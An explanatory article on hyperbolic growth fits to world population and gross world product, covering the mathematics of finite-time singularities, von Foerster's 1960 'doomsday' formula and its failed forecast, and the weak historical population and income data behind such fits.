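# Hyperbolic fits to world population and output, and the singularities they predict

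## What is hyperbolic growth, and why does it reach infinity on a fixed date?

A quantity grows hyperbolically when its percentage growth rate rises as a power of its size, so that the growth curve reaches infinity at a finite date. World population and world economic output both grew in roughly this way for most of recorded history. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted such a curve to two thousand years of population estimates and extrapolated it to an infinite population in November 2026. Physicists, economists and historians have since fitted similar curves to longer and better data, and most of the resulting dates also fall in this century.

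The fits concern world population and gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) uses a GWP series that runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. The first figure is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. That calculation makes sense only in a Malthusian economy, where extra people absorb any gain in output and income per person stays near subsistence. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) tested this account across preindustrial countries and found that better technology and better land went with denser populations, as the theory predicts. Changes in GWP before about 1800 therefore mostly reflect changes in population.

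### From exponential to hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate. Write y for the size of the quantity, t for time in years and dy/dt for the speed at which y increases. Then

dy/dt = s·y

and the growth rate, which is dy/dt divided by y, equals s at every size. The solution is y = y₀·e^(st), where y₀ is the starting value. The doubling time is also constant: at 2% a year it is about 35 years, whether y is a thousand or a billion. An exponential curve eventually passes any bound, but on every particular date it is finite.

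Hyperbolic growth needs one change, an extra exponent B greater than zero:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Dividing by y gives a growth rate of s·y^B, which depends on size. The exponent B is the scale effect. If B = 1, doubling the size doubles the growth rate. If B = 0.5, size has to quadruple before the growth rate doubles. If B = 0, growth is exponential, and if B is negative, the growth rate falls as size increases.

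A positive value of the extra exponent, B, presupposes that the parts of the system interact in a way that benefits them all. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that two groups growing exponentially at the same rate add up to a total that also grows at that rate, so exponential growth requires no contact between them. With B = 1, however, if a population were split into two equal halves that never met, each half would grow at half the rate of the original whole.

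The usual proposed cause is the spread of nonrival ideas, which one person can use without leaving less for others. In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) contrasts the design for a disk drive, which any number of factories can follow at once, with a worker's ability to add, which cannot be in two places at once. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) combined nonrival ideas with a Malthusian economy and derived a population growth rate proportional to population, which is the case B = 1.

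### Where the date comes from

The equation is easier to solve if one follows y^(−B) instead of y. This is the same as 1/y^B, so it shrinks as y grows. By the chain rule its rate of change is −B·y^(−B−1)·dy/dt. Put s·y^(1+B) in place of dy/dt and the powers of y cancel:

d(y^(−B))/dt = −sB

The right-hand side is a constant. So y^(−B) falls along a straight line from its starting value:

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − sB·t

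A line that starts above zero and falls at a constant speed must hit zero, and it does so at

t_c = y₀^(−B)/(sB)

But 1/y^B can be zero only if y is infinite. That is the whole reason for the fixed date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Rewriting the line in terms of the time left gives y^(−B) = sB(t_c − t), and hence

y = [sB(t_c − t)]^(−1/B)

Exponential growth has no singularity because with B = 0 the quantity y^(−B) is always 1, so it never reaches zero. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, stress that any positive power, however small, is enough to produce one. For a starting size of 1 and a starting growth rate of 1% a year, the singularity comes after 100 years with B = 1, after 200 with B = 0.5, and after 1,000 with B = 0.1. They also call the singularity "movable" because its date depends on the starting value.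 With B = 1, a population that starts twice as large reaches it in half the time.

Accelerating growth does not always lead to a singularity. Growth is superexponential if its percentage rate rises over time, and hyperbolic growth is only one kind. In the economist Ronald Lee's 1988 model of population and technology, which Roodman discusses, growth rates depend on the logarithms of the two quantities rather than on powers of them. The model's solutions are double exponentials, of the form e^(e^t), which can accelerate forever but remain finite on every date. It is therefore easier to show that growth accelerated in the past than to show that it followed a curve with a singularity.

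### Shrinking doubling times

The simplest example is y = 100/(100 − t), which has B = 1, s = 0.01 and a singularity at t = 100. The last column of the table shows an exponential curve that starts at the same size and the same 1% growth rate.

| Year t | y = 100/(100 − t) | Growth rate per year | Years to next doubling | Exponential at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 50 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 2 | 2% | 25 | 1.65 |
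| 75 | 4 | 4% | 12.5 | 2.12 |
| 87.5 | 8 | 8% | 6.25 | 2.40 |
| 93.75 | 16 | 16% | 3.125 | 2.55 |

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The sum 50 + 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … never exceeds 100, so infinitely many doublings fit into the century. The exponential curve completes fewer than two doublings in the same period.

In general, each doubling takes a fraction 1 − 2^(−B) of the time remaining, which is half when B = 1 and about 29% when B = 0.5. (Von Foerster and colleagues print a fraction of 0.445 for their population curve, but their formula and exponent give about 0.50.) No single doubling time can therefore describe a hyperbolic curve. For this reason, *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (Nielsen, 2015) warns against applying the "rule of 70" to anything but exponential growth. The rule estimates a doubling time by dividing 70 by the percentage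 growth rate.

World population did grow in this way for a time, with each doubling taking less time than the last. According to the dates Johansen and Sornette list, it took more than 1,600 years to grow from about 300 million to 600 million. Growing from 1 to 2 billion took 123 years, from 1804 to 1927, and growing from 2 to 4 billion took 47 years, ending in 1974. The next doubling, to 8 billion, took about as long, whereas it would have taken roughly half the time if growth had followed a simple hyperbola.

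### Two tests by eye

On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, an exponential curve is a straight line and a hyperbolic curve bends upward. An upward bend rules out exponential growth but isn't enough to tell which other kind of growth it is. Two other plots are better for that purpose.

When B = 1, the solution reduces to 1/y = s(t_c − t), so a plot of 1/y against time is a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity date, t_c. Kremer's population table gives 900 million people in 1800 and 1,625 million in 1900. With population in billions, the reciprocals are 1.11 and 0.615, and the line through them reaches zero in about 2024. Extended backwards, the line gives 622 million for 1700, compared with 610 million in the table, and 385 million for 1500, compared with 425 million. For the year 1 it gives only 100 million, compared with 170 million, so the agreement is good for several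 centuries but poor over two millennia.

In this plot, an upward bend away from the line means slower growth and a downward bend means faster growth, as Nielsen explains. Nielsen sees one straight line from about 1400 to 1950, with no break at the Industrial Revolution. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, uses a different compilation of estimates and sees the slope become about four times steeper around 1700. The plot can also mislead when applied to output. If B = 0.5, then 1/y is proportional to (t_c − t)², a parabola that flattens as it nears zero, so growth appears to slow even though it is still perfectly hyperbolic. Plotting 1/√y, or in general y^(−B), avoids this problem because it gives a straight line for the right B.

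The second test works for any positive B. Taking logarithms of the solution gives

log y = −(1/B)·log(t_c − t) + constant

so log y plotted against log(t_c − t) is a straight line whose slope reveals B. On the horizontal axis the points 1,000, 100 and 10 years before the singularity are equally spaced, and the singularity itself lies infinitely far off the page. Roodman draws GWP this way with t_c set at 2047, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions shrink to ripples along the line. Some of that smoothness comes from the scale. His series spans a factor of about 46,000, so an error of a factor of two takes up only some 6% of the graph's height.

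The more serious weakness is that one must choose t_c before drawing the graph. Johansen and Sornette turned to this method because their direct fits produced many solutions of nearly equal quality. They tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 for population, and all three captured the recent acceleration. Yakovenko reports the resulting values of 1/B as 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, and argues that the plot is suitable for finding the exponent but not the date. The arithmetic supports this. Moving t_c from 2030 to 2050 lengthens the interval between the year 1 and t_c by about 1%, and the interval between 1990 and t_c by half, so only the last few points on the graph help much to determine the date of the singularity.

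### Converting between exponents

Authors use different letters for the same curve. Von Foerster and colleagues make population proportional to 1/(t_c − t)^k, so their k is 1/B. Johansen and Sornette use an exponent z equal to −1/B. A simple hyperbola is proportional to 1/(t_c − t), and a quadratic hyperbola is proportional to 1/(t_c − t)². The last two rows of the table convert the published 1960 estimate for population and Roodman's preferred estimate for GWP.

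| Curve | y proportional to | B | k | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple hyperbola | 1/(t_c − t) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Quadratic hyperbola | 1/(t_c − t)² | 0.5 | 2 | −2 |
| World population, 1960 estimate | 1/(t_c − t)^0.99 | 1.01 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| GWP, 2020 estimate | 1/(t_c − t)^1.82 | 0.55 | 1.82 | −1.82 |

B describes how a quantity's growth rate responds to that quantity's own size, so a quantity with a smaller B can still grow faster than one with a larger B. Korotayev, in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Development*, finds that until the 1970s world population followed a simple hyperbola and world output a quadratic one. If output is proportional to the square of population, the second result follows from the first, because squaring 1/(t_c − t) gives 1/(t_c − t)². Output then has half the B of population but grows at twice the percentage rate on every date.

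### The singularity belongs to the equation

Population and output cannot be infinite, so the equation that produces the infinity must stop describing the world some time before t_c. After t_c, as Yakovenko notes, the simple hyperbola gives a negative number of people. Johansen and Sornette go further and treat a singularity as the sign of an approaching change of regime. The algebra supports only part of that claim, since it shows that the curve must fail by t_c but not how early it will fail or what will follow.

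The infinity arises partly because calculus lets growth feed back on itself in infinitely many, infinitely small steps. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024), the smooth version of a hyperbolic growth model reaches infinity at a finite time, but the version that moves in discrete steps never does. The same is true of y = 100/(100 − t). If growth is added once a year, at a rate set by y at the start of that year, y is about 30 in year 100, when the smooth curve is infinite. Roodman similarly points out that real innovations take time to spread, but adds that growth can still produce enormous numbers despite such delays. In the yearly version of the example, y passes five trillion in year 109.

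## What did the 1960 "doomsday" paper fit, and how did its forecast fare?

Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. He had also trained as a magician in Austria, and MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, sees that stagecraft throughout the doomsday article. The article gives a short argument about why people might multiply differently from other animals, then presents a curve with three fitted numbers.

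### From competition to coalition

The argument starts with an imaginary population that has unlimited food and no enemies. Its members have offspring at one average rate and die at another. The difference between the two rates, which Von Foerster and colleagues call the "productivity" and write as a, stays constant, so the population grows exponentially. Real animals run short of food and space. Biologists therefore usually let a fall as the number of animals, N, rises, and the simplest way to do this is

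a = a₀ − a₁N

Growth then slows as N increases and stops when N reaches a₀/a₁. This produces the S-shaped "logistic" curve, which describes fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes reasonably well. A larger population makes it easier to find a mate, but the extra competition more than cancels that advantage.

Von Foerster and colleagues doubted that this holds for people, because people communicate. They put the difference in terms of game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. Animals that cannot coordinate are in a game with many players, where one animal's gain is nearly always another's loss. People who communicate well enough can form a coalition, and in the limit the whole species acts as a single player whose only opponent is nature. Each new member may then strengthen the coalition, making it better at removing hazards and raising living standards. The growth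 of cities and of mass communication suggested to them that humanity was moving in this direction. So they let productivity rise with numbers:

a = a₀N^(1/k)

This is the hyperbolic equation already described, with 1/k in place of B. In *News just in*, written the day before the supposed doomsday, the mathematician Hart (2026) puts the contrast more simply, noting that people can think, unlike the bacteria multiplying under a teenager's bed.

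The coalition argument explains why a would rise with N, but not why it would rise as a power of N. Von Foerster and colleagues chose that form "tentatively" and estimated the exponent from the data. A good fit would not confirm the coalition argument, since any other process that ties the growth rate to population size in the same way produces the same curve. They concede something close to this when they describe their result as an adequate empirical formula even without the reasoning that led to it.

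### Three fitted numbers

Von Foerster and colleagues used 24 estimates of world population for dates from the time of Christ to 1958, although according to a note they left 1958 out of the calculations. The estimates came from general reference works such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the *World Almanac*, and from League of Nations and United Nations publications. They dropped any figure they suspected of merely repeating another. They then used least squares, which picks the curve that minimises the sum of the squared gaps between curve and data.

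| Parameter | Estimate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| t_c | 2026.87 ± 5.50 | Date at which the curve becomes infinite |
| K | (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹ | Population one year before that date |
| k | 0.990 ± 0.009 | Power of the remaining time |

Together they give the doomsday equation:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The root mean square deviation, a typical gap between the curve and an estimate, was about 7%. The authors had expected productivity to be a "weak" function of population size, but k is so close to 1 that the dependence is not weak at all.

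The deviation of only 7% over two thousand years partly reflects which ancient estimates were available in 1960. The formula gives about 95 million people for the year 1, whereas Kremer's later table has 170 million. A single gap of that size among 24 points would push the root mean square deviation above 7%, so the early figures in the 1960 sample must have been much lower than Kremer's.

The authors also ran the curve backwards, for fun. It gives 200,000 people a million years ago and puts a lone "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, although the estimate they cite for the age of the universe was 24 billion years. They explained that their assumption about communication loses its meaning so far back. They were less cautious about extrapolating forwards, arguing that doomsday lay only 4% beyond their last data point. That is a short extrapolation in time, adding 69 years to two millennia,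 but an infinite one in population, because the formula goes from 2.7 billion people to infinity in those years.

The error of ±5.50 years reflects how far the estimates scatter around a hyperbola and how well they determine its date, assuming that a hyperbola is the right curve. It doesn't allow for changes in the growth process. Even among hyperbolas, the date may be less certain than the error implies. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that lets readers adjust the parameters themselves, suggests that a singularity around 2100 with k = 1.17 also fits reasonably well. That value of k is twenty reported errors away from 0.990, so the published errors, taken at face value, would rule out this fit. Judging by eye is forgiving, which no doubt accounts for part of the difference.

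### Why a Friday in November, and what the authors wanted

The date in the title, 13 November, matches the formula's central estimate to within rounding, since 0.87 of a year is between 317 and 318 days and 13 November is the 317th day. In 1960 *The New York Times* gave a more playful account, which Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) reproduces. The newspaper reported that von Foerster had searched the centre of the range for a suitable date and found a convenient Friday the thirteenth. It was also his birthday. The range covers 11 years, or about 4,000 days, and the fit gives hardly any reason to prefer one day to its neighbours.

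The article's forecast is conditional. According to its subtitle, population will approach infinity if it grows as it has for the last two millennia. The press tended to omit this condition, as in Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960). TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* was more careful, telling readers that von Foerster did not really believe the human race would breed itself to infinity in 66 years. He was using the equation to get attention for a proposal.

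To understand the proposal it helps to know whom the authors were arguing with. Pessimists of the time expected population to outrun food. Von Foerster and colleagues thought them wrong, because the curve had run smoothly through several technological revolutions, which suggested to them that people had always found the means to feed themselves. They expected this to last for at least three more generations. The danger they saw was too many people with enough to eat: their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death". (The draft had "choke", as MacEachern found in von Foerster's papers.)

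Their remedy was a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. This required births to equal deaths, and since nobody proposed to shorten lives, the birth rate had to fall. In 1960 that meant cutting it to about half, or to a little over two children per family. They thought finding any way to hold population constant mattered more than the exact level, and they expected the mechanism to be extraordinarily difficult to set up. They only listed methods that others had suggested, including legislation and heavy taxes on families with more than two children. They also mentioned space travel, but regretted that the travellers could not be allowed to return.

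MacEachern finds the article unclear on whether this meant birth control or coercion. The best clue he offers is an exchange of letters in the archive. In November 1960 a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who was pregnant again in middle age, wrote to von Foerster that women would soon bring numbers down if the law let them have only the children they wanted. He replied that he agreed wholeheartedly and would use what influence he had. His reply was a sympathetic private letter, not a policy, but it suggests that he would have been content with a peoplo-stat that worked through women's own decisions.

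### The forecast against the count

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, both in billions. The formula values use whole-number years for t, and the UN figures are rounded.

| Year | Formula | UN estimate | Formula ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.93 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 0.88 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 0.94 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 1.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 1.6 |
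| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 3.4 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | 25 |

For about three decades the formula's forecasts were too low. They overtook actual population at the end of 1993 or early in 1994, almost exactly halfway between publication and doomsday. Moffett (1994) put world population at about 5.6 billion that year, and the formula gives 5.6 billion for the first day of 1994. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, also noticed the halfway timing, though he has population still slightly above the forecast at that point. The forecasts soon became much too high. The formula reaches 8.3 billion in 2004, but DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, gives that as the current population.

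Other accounts date the failure a little differently. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, describes the formula as accurate until the 1990s, and *End of the world in 2026?* dates its divergence from the actual population to around 2000. These accounts disagree less than it seems, because the two curves crossed in 1993 or 1994 at a shallow angle and took several years to separate visibly on a graph.

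A hyperbola requires growth to keep speeding up, and world population stopped doing so well before the crossing. Population passed 4 billion in 1974, about 12% above the formula's figure of a little under 3.6 billion. *The day the world population reached five billion* (1987) dates the 5 billion mark to 11 July 1987, when the formula gave 4.7 billion, so the lead had shrunk to 6%. Over those thirteen years population grew by about 1.7% a year, while the curve required an average of 2.2%. Population was still above the curve in 1987 only because it had been so far above it in 1974.

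People at the time could not see this as clearly because their population counts were different. *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050* (Keyfitz 1977), a demographer's paper written mostly in September 1976, says the world was only then passing 4 billion. That figure was about 8% above the formula's, and a fall from 8% to 6% over the following decade would have been hard to distinguish from noise in the data.

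The formula's forecast stayed within about 12% for more than thirty years, which is useful by most standards. Yet this was an easy period for a hyperbola. In 1960 its growth rate was 1.5% a year and its doubling time was more than 30 years, both ordinary for the period, and many less dramatic curves through the same data would have done about as well. The predictions that could have distinguished the hyperbola from its rivals all came late, and they failed. By Shendruk's account of the formula, population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

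### The dispute in *Science*

The article became something of a sensation. Walt Kelly worked it into his comic strip *Pogo*, and von Foerster told the editor of *Science* that he himself was being squeezed to death by the responses. In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists an exchange that continued, with long gaps, until 1990.

The 24 March 1961 issue of *Science* printed several letters under the heading "Doomsday", including one by Robertson, Bond and Cronkite and others by Howland and Shinbrot, with a reply in which Von Foerster and colleagues defended themselves. In June the demographer Ansley Coale contributed a letter on population density and growth, and received an answer several times as long. MacEachern found that Von Foerster had sent *Science* a withering rebuttal of one letter, then hurriedly rewrote it when he learned at the last moment that the letter's author was joking.

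Demographers objected that the doubling time in the formula shrinks towards zero, while a population can hardly double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. This is correct, but the formula's doubling time does not fall below nine months until the spring of 2025, near the very end of the curve. Birth rates set a stricter limit. Even in countries with very large families, births have rarely gone much above 50 a year per 1,000 people, so population could barely grow faster than 5% a year even if nobody died. The formula's growth rate passes 5% in 2007, so this limit rules out the last two decades of the curve. World population had already fallen below the curve more than ten years before 2007.

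Harold Dorn, a public health expert, was more scathing. In *Science* in 1962, he predicted that the forecast would set a record for how quickly it was proved unreliable (quoted on Slashdot). It did prove unreliable, but not as quickly as he expected. In the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, the world's population was higher than the formula predicted.

In April 1962 von Foerster and colleagues published a further reply, titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". A projection works out what would follow from stated assumptions about births and deaths, and it can be correct even if those assumptions never come true. A forecast is a claim about what will happen. By its subtitle, the 1960 article is a projection. But von Foerster and colleagues also wrote in it that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, and that they had considerable confidence in technology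 keeping pace. Those two claims are forecasts, and it's reasonable to judge them as such.

The quarrel was partly over method. Demographers projected population from fertility and mortality, and generally expected it to stabilize. The natural scientists fitted a single curve to total population and saw no sign that it would stabilize. Umpleby, who in 1990 called the dispute a "scientific revolution in demography", sided with the natural scientists. Merchant (2022), in *Environmental Malthusianism and demography*, describes a wider antagonism between demographers and those who blamed population growth for environmental damage. Von Foerster fits neither group easily, since he worried about population size but expected food technology to keep up.

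Later checks of the forecast mostly compared the population's size with the formula, rather than its acceleration. In July 1975 the mathematician James Serrin asked in *Science* whether doomsday was on target. By current estimates, the world population was then near its greatest lead over the formula. Umpleby followed in September 1987, two months after the population reached five billion, with "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The title was accurate, but the lead had already halved and would disappear within six or seven years. The ecologist Edward Deevey replied in the same journal with "Of Doomsday and the Lower Mississippi", probably a reference to Mark Twain's joke that a river which keeps getting shorter must one day be less than two miles long.

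### The 2026 reassessments

In October 2026, as the forecast date approached, *Science*, which had published the original paper, ran a commentary by the economist Javier Birchenall, "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". Slashdot quotes him as calling the equation's failure a cautionary tale about "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". If he means the post-war boom, the description doesn't quite fit. Population rose from roughly 3 billion in 1960 to 4 billion in 1974, or about 2% a year, which is faster than the formula required, so von Foerster and colleagues had not simply extended the boom. If he means the whole long acceleration in population growth, the warning applies to every hyperbolic fit to population, however good the data.

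Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, credits Birchenall with recovering the 1960 paper's modelling innovation and early successes, but objects that he missed the joke. Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him, describes it as tongue-in-cheek and says its larger point was that past data cannot predict the future of a system that adapts and regulates itself. Von Foerster also wanted humanity to act on population growth instead of waiting for finite resources to impose a limit.

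There is good evidence for part of this. *TIME* reported in 1960 that von Foerster didn't believe in the infinity, and the text is full of jokes. It also plainly contains a call to act. The lesson about prediction is harder to find. The 1960 article treats the smoothness of the past curve as grounds for confidence about the next three generations, which is nearly the opposite of warning against induction. Von Foerster later defended the article in earnest, or at least, as MacEachern puts it, without ever breaking character. Rocha may well be right about what von Foerster thought in later life, but his intentions don't affect the curve, which later authors took up as a serious description of population growth.

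Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, said in an interview (Gibbs 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*) that the choice of day was a birthday joke without scientific support, because the date carried an error of five and a half years either way. Taken literally, this means that the passing of 13 November 2026 does not refute the forecast, since the range extends to the spring of 2032. The population figure is much stronger evidence against the forecast. With t_c at the upper end of the range and K and k unchanged, the formula still gives about 33 billion people for November 2026, four times the actual number. To match the actual 8.3 billion, t_c would have to move to 2049, a shift of four times the stated error.

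Cohen also criticized von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the equation, in which the growth rate depends only on the number of people, but less fair to the article, which ends by calling for smaller families. The global birth rate is now roughly half its 1960 level, as Shendruk notes. Von Foerster and colleagues had called for a cut of that size, and it happened without a worldwide peoplo-stat. Population has kept growing, though far more slowly than their curve predicted.

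## How reliable are the long-run figures for population and output?

The 1960 formula's predictions did not match modern population counts, which are accurate to within about 1%. The figures for the two thousand years of growth that had made the formula look plausible are much less reliable. Federico and Tena-Junguito (2023), in *How many people on earth?*, note that only 24 sovereign countries took a census between 1855 and 1864, and 49 between 1925 and 1934. World totals for earlier centuries are mostly estimates, and those for ancient times are close to guesses.

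### Counting people before there were censuses

For dates before 10,000 BCE, Kremer and Roodman both use three figures that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960: 125,000 people in 1,000,000 BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. Deevey got the figure for 300,000 BCE by multiplying an assumed density of 0.012 people per square kilometre by an inhabited area of 85 million square kilometres. The economist Robin Hanson dismissed such numbers as "forty year old speculations" and preferred two newer ones, but Roodman found problems with both. The first, 20,000 people two million years ago, comes from genetic evidence and covers only the group from which people alive today descend. Many others may have lived at the time. The second, half a million people sometime between 1,000,000 and 500,000 BCE, seems to contain an arithmetic error, since the stated density and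 area multiply to 9.65 million. Roodman kept Deevey's figures because nobody had clearly improved on them.

From 10,000 BCE to 1900, Kremer and Roodman rely on the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), which Colin McEvedy, a psychiatrist by profession, and Richard Jones wrote for a general audience. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, worked out how they got their numbers. Where a country had a census, they started from the earliest one and worked backwards. Elsewhere they guessed how many people its economy could have supported, or borrowed the growth rate of a similar country. Afghanistan has exactly half the population of Iran in every year before 1900. About 35% of countries exactly double in population between the years 1 and 1000. McEvedy and Jones were open about this. For the Maghreb, they wrote, there is "really nothing on which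 to base any calculations before the 19th century". For the world before 10,000 BCE they drew partly on the population density of modern gorillas, according to Newberry, in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*

The French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben was just as frank. He collected published figures for each country, then "drew a curve through these figures and extended it into the past", as Newberry quotes him. The table *Historical Estimates of World Population* gives his estimate for the year 1 as 255 million people, compared with 170 million for McEvedy and Jones. His curve also has a different shape, falling from 256 million in 200 to 206 million in 400, while theirs stays level at 190 million.

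Many researchers now use HYDE, the History Database of the Global Environment. Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues (2017), in *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene*, combine population estimates with rules for allocating land use, from 10,000 BCE to 2015. Newberry found its earlier population figures essentially identical to those of McEvedy and Jones. HYDE is still useful here because it comes with margins of error:

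| Date | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | ±100% |
| 1 CE | ±75% |
| 1700 | ±25% |
| 1900 | ±5% |
| 2000 onwards | ±1% |

Klein Goldewijk and colleagues do not say how likely the true population is to fall within these ranges. The first range extends down to zero people. The range for the year 1, applied to McEvedy and Jones's estimate of 170 million, runs from about 43 million to 298 million, which still excludes the demographer John Durand's upper estimate of 330 million. Because of these margins, Roodman gives the oldest observations a third of the weight of modern ones.

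### Why agreement between sources proves little

Estimates of world population for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%, though there are exceptions, such as the year 1. This agreement provides little reassurance, because researchers mostly copied and adjusted one another's figures rather than working from separate evidence. Newberry traces some of the borrowing. McEvedy and Jones relied heavily on estimates made decades earlier. Kremer took his figures for 10,000 BCE to 1900 from them, and the economist Angus Maddison used their work extensively for dates before 1500. The demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci took his early figures from Biraben. HYDE then drew on McEvedy and Jones, Maddison and Livi-Bacci. Checking Kremer's table against HYDE is therefore a weak test, because both rely largely on McEvedy and Jones.

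The consensus on population since 1650 is older still. Caldwell and Schindlmayr (2002), in *Historical Population Estimates*, trace it to the American statistician Walter Willcox, who wanted to show that population grew in the 17th century as evidence that European expansion had a worldwide effect. They think this made him too ready to accept poorly supported figures. They consider the estimates for Africa before the 20th century the most suspect, and doubt that anyone will establish reliable figures for dates before the 18th century.

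Some authors chose figures because they suited a curve, which is a worse problem for hyperbolic fits than copying. McEvedy and Jones defended their low total for the year 1 by saying it fitted better on the "exponentially rising curve that everyone agrees best describes mankind's population growth". Biraben complained that most authors filled the gaps in the ancient evidence by assuming more or less regular exponential growth.

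McEvedy and Jones put smoothness into the data but not a singularity, because an exponential curve has none. The smoothness of the long curve had impressed von Foerster and his colleagues in the estimates available in 1960. With 170 million people in the year 1 and 265 million in 1000, population grew by about 0.044% a year. Replacing the first figure with Biraben's 255 million reduces growth to 0.004% a year, and replacing it with Durand's lower estimate of 270 million gives a slight fall in population over the thousand years.

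### Output before anyone measured it

A long GWP series needs figures for income per person as well as for population. Maddison estimated GWP for the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700, 1820, 1870 and 1913, and for more recent dates. He used 1990 international dollars, which allow for price differences between countries. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (De Long, 1998) extended the figures back to one million BCE by inferring income from population growth.

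De Long started with the period from 1820 to about the Second World War, for which he had Maddison's income figures. Over that period, each additional percentage point of annual population growth went with $1,165 more income per person. In his Malthusian interpretation, people with more to eat raise more surviving children, so the growth rate indicates how far income stood above subsistence. He then used this relationship to estimate incomes from Kremer's population growth rates. The estimate is about $340 a year where population was barely growing, and growth of 0.1% a year would add about $117.

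*Estimates of World GDP*, as reprinted by Equitable Growth (2014), describes this kind of inference as making data up "out of thin air" and defends it more fully than the original did. A preindustrial population with plenty of land and food can grow by about 2.5% a year, as European settlers in the Americas did. World population grew by only about 0.07% a year from 5000 BCE to 1345, so most people must have been poor. Skeletons support this independently, since men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches in height, compared with 69 inches today. Height is good evidence of poverty, but it is not precise enough to show whether income was $350 or $500. It also doesn't give the same support for dates before agriculture, when men were about as tall as they are today.

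Roodman doubts that we can learn much about the millennia the world spent in Malthusian conditions from a relationship from the 19th and early 20th centuries, when it was escaping them. Maddison's later figures allow a limited check. The table shows De Long's series without a separate adjustment for new goods.

| Year | Population (millions) | De Long's income per person | Maddison's income per person |
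|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | $344 | none (Roodman assumes $400) |
| 1 CE | 170 | $404 | $467 |
| 1000 | 265 | $494 | $453 |
| 1500 | 425 | $512 | $566 |

De Long's method produces a large rise in income in the first thousand years CE and a small one in the next five hundred. Maddison's estimates show a slight fall and then a large rise. His early figures are also rough, so the disagreement doesn't prove De Long wrong.

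Roodman builds his series on Maddison's figures. He assumes an income of $400 for 10,000 BCE and earlier, then fills in the missing dates before 1500 by letting the logarithm of income change in proportion to the logarithm of population. Between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, for example, population rises from 4 million to 170 million and income from $400 to $467. By 1000 BCE population has reached 50 million, about two-thirds of its logarithmic rise, so income is given the same share of its logarithmic rise, which puts it at about $444. Roodman points out that this method can be wrong in the short run. In his series income falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 because population fell, although historians think that European incomes rose after the Black Death.

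With either method, income per person adds little to the early growth of GWP. Between 10,000 BCE and 1500, population in Roodman's sources grew about 106-fold and income per person only 1.4-fold. In logarithms, population accounts for 93% of the growth in output over that period, but only about half between 1500 and 2019. If a hyperbola fits population before 1500, another will therefore fit GWP, whatever really happened to output. The two fits are not independent evidence of hyperbolic growth, and any mistake in the early population figures affects both.

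### Guinnane's objection

In a 2023 article in the *Journal of Economic History*, Guinnane argues that the population figures for most countries before 1500 are little more than guesses, which is a more serious problem than wide margins of error. A statistical analysis of guesses, he says, only recovers what the guessers believed. In an interview with Long Now, he recalled being baffled that scholar after scholar cited population data of a kind that, as far as he knew, did not exist.

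The problem is most obvious when economists use population to measure prosperity. McEvedy and Jones often estimated population from what they believed about a country's economy. This weakens Ashraf and Galor's cross-country test, which used their atlas, because McEvedy and Jones had to some extent already assumed the link between technology and population density that the test found. Many of the countries in the test are also not separate observations. Ashraf and Galor divided regional totals among them by land area, which gave every country in a region the same growth rate. When Guinnane removed these countries, the main result remained statistically significant, but its size changed greatly.

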